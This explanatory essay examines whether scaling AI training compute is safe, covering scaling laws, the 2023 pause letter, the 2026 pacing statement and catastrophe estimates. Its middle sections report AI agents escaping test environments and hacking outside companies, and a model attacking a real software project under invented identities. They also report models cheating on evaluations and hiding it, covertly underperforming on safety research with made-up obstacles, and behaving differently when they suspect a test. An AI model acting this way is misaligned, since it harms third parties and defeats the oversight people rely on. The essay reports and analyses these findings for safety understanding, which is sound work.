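# Is It Ethical and Safe to Build Much Larger AI Training Compute?

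## What is being scaled up, and what is the dispute about?

Chatbots, coding agents and most other well-known AI systems are large neural networks, and developers have made them more capable partly by using more computation to train them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has grown several-fold a year since 2020 for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. People inside and outside the AI companies disagree about whether that growth should continue. Some researchers think it risks an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control over its future. Others think holding back would lead to more deaths or make such a catastrophe more likely.

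### What a training run does

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pre-training, the first stage, the model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for successful behaviour, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program.

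Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding. One such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is a count of them. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, operations per second, which describes a chip rather than a training run.)

The number of operations used in training is approximately C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter for each token. Working backwards to calculate how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more for a total of six.

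Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, FLOP. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would need about 3,800 years to do this. A hundred thousand of them running at 40% of full speed would need five weeks. By the same formula, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 400 times less. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

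The formula is an approximation that fits pre-training best. It ignores the computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models N should count only that fraction. Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation because the model must also generate the attempts for which it is rewarded.

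### Scaling laws

Developers kept paying for larger runs because the results were surprisingly predictable. The usual measure of prediction error is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to a model's size, its data or its training compute.

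Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss fell as C^-0.05, where C is the compute. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by 21%. Halving the loss would take a million times the compute. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%, and an 11% cut, to a loss of 2.67, raises that to about 7%.

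This fit was influential, but its advice on how to use compute was soon superseded. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, including a gain of more than 7% on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects.

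The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, is the ratio used in the trillion-parameter example above. Developers often depart from it on purpose. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training a smaller model for far longer than the rule advises yields a model that is cheap to run.

The later fits also include a floor below which the loss cannot fall. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because not every next word can be predicted. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and they re-estimated E at about 1.82. Scaling can reduce only the part of the loss above this floor. According to Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, that part falls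 as C^-0.155 or C^-0.178, depending on the constants used, so ten times the compute removes 30 to 34% of it. They attribute most of the apparent conflict with the 2020 exponent to the earlier fit's lack of a floor, its small models and its different way of counting parameters.

The two kinds of formula roughly agree over the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied, but not beyond it. For the trillion-parameter example, the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give a loss of about 1.88, only 0.06 above the floor. Ten times more compute would lower the loss to about 1.86, a cut of 1% rather than 11%. The exact figure is unreliable because the largest model used to fit the formula had only some 16 billion parameters, but the result is still a good reason not to apply the 11% figure to present-day models.

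Loss is also different from ability, and a small change in one may go with a large change in the other. Both additional compute and algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reach the same capability with less compute, can lower loss. For example, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, changed how parameters are adjusted and reached losses for which the standard method needed up to 1.4 times the compute.

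### Three meanings of "more compute"

People who argue about "more compute" often mean different quantities. One is the size of a single training run, which C = 6ND estimates. Another is research compute, which is all the computation a developer spends on making better models, including experiments and final training runs. The third is the stock of AI chips installed in the world's data centres, whatever their use. A company could buy many chips to serve its customers without ever training a larger model, or run ten times as many experiments while keeping its largest run the same size.

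The growth rates also differ. Those in the table come from two Epoch AI publications, *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Meaning | Growth | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Larger single runs | 5× a year since 2020 | Operations used to train frontier language models |
| More research compute | About 4× a year in 2024 and 2025 | All of OpenAI's computing power, including what serves users; only a stand-in |
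| More installed chips | 2.5× a year since 2024 | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter |
| | About 3× in 2025 | Computing power of the world's whole stock of AI chips |

Growth of 5× a year means a doubling every 5.2 months, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is 4× to 6× a year. Developers increase training compute by using more chips at once, using better chips, and training for longer. Longer training has supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but it may soon stop adding to it. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep runs under about nine months, and on the current trend frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. The 5× trend is least certain for the period since early 2025, because outsiders have had little data on closed models since then.

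The evidence on research compute is thinner still. OpenAI's total compute grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later, but that total includes both research and answering users' questions. Newer figures measure spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These figures also cover every use, and spending is only a loose guide to the number of operations because the price of chip time fluctuates.

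Growth in AI chip sales has slowed. The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5× a year since. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of what was then running, while much of the rest went to uses such as recommendation systems and smaller companies' models. The number of chips at a single site matters more directly for the largest training runs. The record for one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and is now the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, at the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis.

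These rates cannot all continue. If two companies hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the industry can make chips. To keep quadrupling their compute each year, investment would then have to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up the economy dramatically. So scaling could slow within a few years for lack of chips and money, even if no one deliberately slows it.

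### From a pause to pacing

The public argument took its present shape in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. An open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. A pause here means halting specified AI development for a set time or until a condition is met. Under the letter's proposal, the pause should be public and verifiable, and governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts should write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

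The letter called for a halt to the race to ever-larger models, not to AI development in general. It cited OpenAI's own remark that at some point the most advanced projects should agree to limit the growth of compute. It never defined "more powerful", so it was unclear whether the threshold referred to compute or capability. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. Most of the best-known signatories came from universities and from outside the leading laboratories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, although a few DeepMind researchers also signed. The companies did not stop, and training compute kept growing.

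Three years later, the call came from employees of frontier AI companies. More than 1,100 of them had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, and the count had passed 1,200 by the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, which Amodei co-authored.

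The timing was partly due to an accident that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. Its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, all to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

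The employees asked for something milder than a pause. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means controlling how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily halting them, and the statement requests only the means to do this in case they are needed. The concern in 2023 was about training a model larger than GPT-4, whereas the concern in 2026 is that AI that carries out AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea in statements quoted by Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

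### Questions of fact and questions of value

Signing that statement commits a person to fairly little, and the signers' comments show that much remains in dispute. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in "a deadly race" and that going slower would give it much-needed time. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that he signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis.

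Gao and Sawyer disagree, at least partly, about whether restraint would reduce the danger, which is a question of fact. Whether greater scale creates danger in the first place is also a question of fact. Both are hard to settle because they concern systems that do not exist yet and how rival companies and governments would react. Still, evidence bears on both questions, and two people who start far apart could move closer as it comes in.

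How much risk is acceptable depends on values as well as facts. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a possible regulation requiring companies to incur less than 1% existential risk per month. Whether a company meets that limit is a factual question, though a very difficult one. But a developer that stayed just under the limit for a year would run an existential risk of about 11%, and people who agree on that figure may still disagree about whether any benefit could justify it. The 2023 letter's standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" would presumably rule out such a risk.

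Who should decide is also a question of values. The 2023 letter held that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Several of those leaders signed the 2026 statement, which calls for US government action and international cooperation. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it and added that he would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

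## Does more training compute make AI more dangerous?

The argument that larger training runs are dangerous has three steps: more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error brings new abilities, and some of those abilities make harm possible. People may misuse a model. A model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Or AI may speed up AI research, so that much stronger models arrive before anyone has learned to control them. Because of scaling laws, the first step is about as well supported as any claim in the field. The evidence for the later steps is weaker, and it is unclear whether scale makes misalignment better or worse.

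### From lower error to new abilities

Abilities are much less steady than the loss because they depend on getting particular things right, whereas the loss averages over a great many tokens. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the point at which the predictability disappears. They gave twelve multiple-choice tests to five families of language models, none with more than 13 billion parameters, and measured how closely a model's score on each question rose with its training compute.

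On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Schaeffer and colleagues first measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer out of everything it could have written next. For about 90% of the questions, this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75. But a multiple-choice test compares the correct answer only with the wrong answers listed. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 100%, the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to 40%. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

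For example, suppose that on a multiple-choice question, a small model gives the correct option a probability of 5% and the most likely wrong option 4%. A larger model gives them 10% and 12%. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer, but it gets the question wrong. Forecasting the test score therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities that models will assign to wrong answers, and no scaling law yet does that reliably.

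When a single mistake can ruin a long task, steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden new ability. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish the whole task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time.

Forecasts are more accurate when they predict what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute, rather than the score of any one model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results from about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated a ceiling, a score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute should not exceed. They fitted the ceiling to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

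On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That result alone is weak evidence that the ceiling was accurate, because a ceiling set far too high would have every model below it and still miss the target by only two points. A second measure, which penalises a ceiling for being far from the actual scores, was also stable. Taking compute into account helped only moderately. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share below the ceiling missed its target by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute.

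Among models with 13 billion parameters, the best attainable score on hard competition math problems kept rising, from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam that mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of both gains may be due to compute, since developers now train models of a given size on far more text. But algorithmic progress was clearly important too, especially for mathematics.

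These results cover exam questions, mostly answered by models whose parameters anyone can download. Hacking computers and planning laboratory work probably depend on reasoning at least as much as on stored knowledge. I therefore expect these abilities to develop more like mathematical ability, which would make compute a poor guide to when models will acquire them.

 

Progress within one company can also be uneven. Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores between Claude Opus 4.6 and its next frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

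### From abilities to harm

There is fairly good evidence that stronger models offer more help with misuse, but little evidence about how much damage would follow. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes results from a trial Anthropic ran to assess biological risk. Thirteen of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Both results are judgements about what would have happened without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how novel its ideas were.

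In computer security, the same skills help attackers and defenders. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws in a test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mozilla used the model to find and fix flaws in Firefox. Whether an ability leads to harm also depends on who can use it. The widely available Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, so two products of a single training run can carry quite different risks of misuse.

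Hacking also provides the clearest examples of ability making misbehaviour dangerous. OpenAI's agents were able to break into outside companies in July 2026 only because they were good enough at hacking. In the same month, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed to reach its assigned target in a simulated network and attacked a real open-source project instead. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed. The test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses with its generally released models. A weaker model with the same disposition might simply have failed the test.

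AI that speeds up AI research would do harm indirectly, by strengthening every other step and leaving less time to notice problems. The evaluator METR has estimated that AI already makes research at Anthropic substantially faster. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recounts that OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be the first model it had released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But developers have some control over this ability. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic deliberately kept Mythos 5.2 roughly level with Opus 5.5 in skills such as improving the design of language models, and found no loss in related skills such as coding. A model can therefore be more capable overall without being more capable at everything that matters for risk.

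### Do larger models behave worse?

A larger model may understand its instructions better and make fewer mistakes, but it may also be better at pursuing a goal that nobody wanted it to have. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

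The best way to separate the effects of size from those of method is to compare models that differ in little except size. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study whether models fail consistently or erratically. They asked each model every question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias, while one that keeps changing its answer has a lot of variance. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

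The researchers tested Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU questions grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on the easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Reasoning length was a stronger indicator of inconsistent errors than model size was.

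In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of various sizes to imitate a simple algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Increasing model size reduced bias much faster than variance. The larger models learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, that would weaken one of the main arguments for expecting a catastrophe from scale. But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and this share can rise while both variance and bias fall. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, with 0.20 from variance and 0.20 from bias, and a larger model has an error of 0.10, with 0.08 from variance and 0.02 from bias.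 The larger model is more incoherent by this measure (80% compared with 50%), although it has less of both kinds of error.

The result is also hard to apply to goals, because consistently choosing the wrong answer in an exam is not the same as pursuing an unwanted aim. Hägele and colleagues add that, in their tasks, training rewarded something close to what its designers wanted. Where training rewards something else, they worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. Developers face this problem in practice, since a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work.

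Some failures of frontier models are quite consistent. Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack on the real project in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The replays all started from the same events, so they provide little evidence of how often the model would get into such a situation. They show that capable models can respond to the same situation very differently.

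*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by AISI, compares models of differing capability. It counts any attempt to reach a goal by a shortcut that the task forbids or puts out of scope as cheating. AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). All five sometimes cheated, and AISI found no clear trend with capability. It inferred that training methods, including alignment training, strongly influence cheating. That seems plausible, but five models are too few to rule out an effect of capability, since even a correlation of 0.85 would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

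### Mixed results from the frontier

There are more comparisons between successive models from the same company, and their results are mixed. The table draws on Help Net Security, OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, an account of OpenAI's November report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*), and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

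| Behaviour in the test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Used credentials or files from outside its test environment | Mythos 5: 39% of scenarios | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Went beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% of cases | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Carried out simulated, unauthorised attacks on software suppliers | GPT-5.6 Sol: less likely | GPT-6 Astra: more likely |
| Graded items completed when the task looked like safety research, compared with capabilities research | GPT-5.6 Sol: essentially equal | GPT-6 Astra: about 10%, compared with 16% |

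Anthropic's improvement came from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. The intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, was at 21%. The models also became better at hacking over the same period, so in this case behaviour improved as ability increased.

The two middle rows compare the same pair of OpenAI models but show opposite results. OpenAI designed a test after the Hugging Face incident and ran GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards it has in normal use. A test modelled on a known failure can show whether a developer has fixed that failure. AISI tested a different kind of overstepping, and its result suggests that the fix did not extend to all similar behaviour.

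The result on safety research is especially worrying because people may need AI's help to make later models safe. In August 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions on safety projects and reporting obstacles that did not exist. The company then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. When OpenAI excluded open refusals, the six-point gap between the two versions shrank only to five points. It fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI also excluded every run in which the model's written reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

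OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research, and it thinks the most likely explanation is excessive caution. Telling the model to be careful made the performance gap 50% larger. But the company's monitors did not flag most of the sessions that had first alarmed its staff, according to the report as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Thezvi argues that a misaligned model that held back safety work could help produce a misaligned successor. Even if today's model has no such plan, a later one might, and its behaviour could go unnoticed.

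The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. One of the automatic graders in that stage tended to give higher scores for quietly underperforming than for openly refusing or fully completing a task, though OpenAI could not establish that this caused the problem. If it did, the problem came from what the training rewarded. More reinforcement learning might strengthen this behaviour, but the same compute with a better grader might not produce it.

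Improving an ability can itself make a model's behaviour worse, as another OpenAI model shows. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release after finding that the model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. The company had reduced the model's tendency to give up early. An agent that persists past obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are meant to stop it. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the right balance was hard to find.

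Comparisons across companies suggest that frontier models need not cheat often. Gray Swan, a safety startup, gave agents 25 scenarios in which they could pass a check without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two of the most capable models were among those that cheated least. Yet OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, so a low cheating rate does not guarantee good behaviour in other respects.

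Even a low rate of cheating can matter when agents do a lot of work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as wanting rates very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

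A more capable model can also do more damage each time it fails. According to thezvi's summary in *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic's point was that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model so far, but its failures could also be the most dangerous. People give a more capable model harder tasks and supervise it less. Anthropic cut the rate in the first row of the table about thirteenfold. The expected harm from that behaviour would still rise if the later model had more than thirteen times as many opportunities to misbehave, or if each failure did more than thirteen times as much damage.

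None of these frontier comparisons isolates the effect of training compute. Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 may differ in data, reinforcement learning and alignment training as well as compute. An improvement in behaviour may come from better alignment work that hides a harmful effect of scale, and a decline may come from a badly chosen reward. Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 5 was less aligned than more capable models in its Opus and Mythos classes has the same problem. A cleaner experiment would train models with the same method at several levels of compute, then measure how often they overstep their instructions. The Qwen3 comparison comes closest to this, but it stops at 32 billion parameters and measures wrong answers to exam questions.

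### What testing before release can miss

All these results depend on models behaving in tests roughly as they do in use, and that assumption is getting harder to defend. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were in a test, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which had voiced it much more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that this awareness made its tests of the model much less useful.

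The distortion could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as likely tests and in 20% of other cases. If it classifies 90% of test runs as likely tests, the measured rate will be 2.9%. If it classifies only 10% of real tasks that way, the rate in use will be about 18%. No one knows the true figures for any frontier model, and there would be no distortion if a model behaved the same way in both kinds of case.

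Suspicion of being tested can also make a model's behaviour worse. AISI found that Mythos 5's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated and used this to justify attacking them. So a model that mistakes a real situation for a test may do things it would otherwise avoid, and a high rate of misbehaviour in an obviously artificial test may overstate the danger in ordinary use.

Asking models about their conduct does not solve the problem. In AISI's study of cheating, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI combines automatic monitoring with manual review of transcripts, but this takes time and the monitor can miss cases.

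Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 is a reason to be cautious about any overall verdict. In the model's system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than that of all earlier Claude models except Mythos Preview. It also warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The attack on the real software project happened after that. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged that the recent incidents had made it more uncertain about risk.

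Testing can itself create danger. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after its agents acted against real people. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. While such tests are paused, an outside evaluator learns less about the abilities that cause the most concern.

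A model can also do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that recent events had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. A month later, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be working offline got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

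## How likely is catastrophe, and why do expert estimates differ?

Several more things would have to go wrong before AI agents that escape a test environment could cause human extinction. Informed people put the chance of that anywhere from well under 1% to near certainty. Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions, but much of it is real disagreement.

### Two premises and four ways to survive

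In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne base the case for catastrophe on two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They consider the next few thousand years. They count humanity as destroyed if people die out, the population falls drastically for thousands of years, or people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. An AI that ran the world's governments but left people free in their own lives would not count.

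They then describe four "survival stories", ways in which one of the premises could turn out false. In the first, a technical plateau, the science proves too hard for AI ever to become powerful enough to threaten humanity. They doubt this, given how well scaling has worked so far. They add that AI might be dangerous enough without being superintelligent (far more capable than any human), because millions of human-level systems could control weapons and much of the economy. In the second, a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. The ban would have to last for millennia, even though every country and company could gain by breaking it. A serious accident might create the will for a ban, but accidents and deaths often don't, as with air pollution, which kills roughly seven million people a year.

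The other two stories allow AI to become extremely powerful. In the alignment story, its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. An AI that was merely indifferent to people, such as one that cared only about mathematics, would fit this story. But even that AI might compete with people for energy or resist their control, and companies would have little use for it and would keep building others. In the oversight story, people detect dangerous systems and disable them. Every way of doing this relies on something fallible, such as a supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up over thousands of years.

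Catastrophe requires all four stories to fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each of these chances is 50%, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each is 90%, it is 0.9^4, or about 66%. The table gives five sets of guesses from the paper. The middle columns show the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

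| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Has most faith in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Has most faith in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each story nine times the chance that the pessimist does, and gets a probability of catastrophe 6,561 times lower. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. They point out that even someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must be at least 75% sure of alignment or oversight to keep the total risk at or below 5%, because 20% × 25% = 5%. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish which inputs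 are reasonable. Someone who is 95% sure of alignment or oversight gets a total of 1%, and we can judge whether 95% is too high only by examining the arguments about those two stories.

Judging each story separately is also an easy way to misuse the method. Suppose there are four stories, and AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to survive. Each story fails 90% of the time if survival is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. The chance that all four fail is about 33%, the average of 66% and 0.01%. Multiplying each story's overall 50% chance of failing gives only 6%, because it ignores that one story's failure is evidence that survival is hard, which makes the others more likely to fail too.

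Leaving out a survival story, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that humanity might survive because well-behaved AIs keep the others in check, and that an estimate based on only four stories is therefore an upper bound. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that the overestimate is large. Its size depends on the missing story's chance of success. A fifth story with a 50% chance would halve every figure in the last column.

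### From near-certain doom to slow change

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are close to certain of the second premise. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if developers build superhuman AI with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the book claims that AI can go well past the human level, and that once a system can rewrite itself, the goals its developers specified in training will no longer be the ones that matter. It also claims that developers cannot inspect a neural network's plans, because they grow these networks rather than design them.

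Training rewards an AI's behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who like sweet food and sex, and who went on to invent artificial sweeteners and contraception. An AI could likewise end up with goals that match its developers' wishes only under training conditions.

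Whatever its goals were, the AI could probably achieve more of them if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. The idea that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones is called instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superhuman AI would win the resulting conflict with humans, so its developers would have to get its goals right on the first attempt.

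They therefore expect alignment and oversight to fail, and they don't expect technical progress to plateau. They see a ban as the only remaining option, so they want an international treaty. Soares calls the death of literally everyone "the most likely outcome" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

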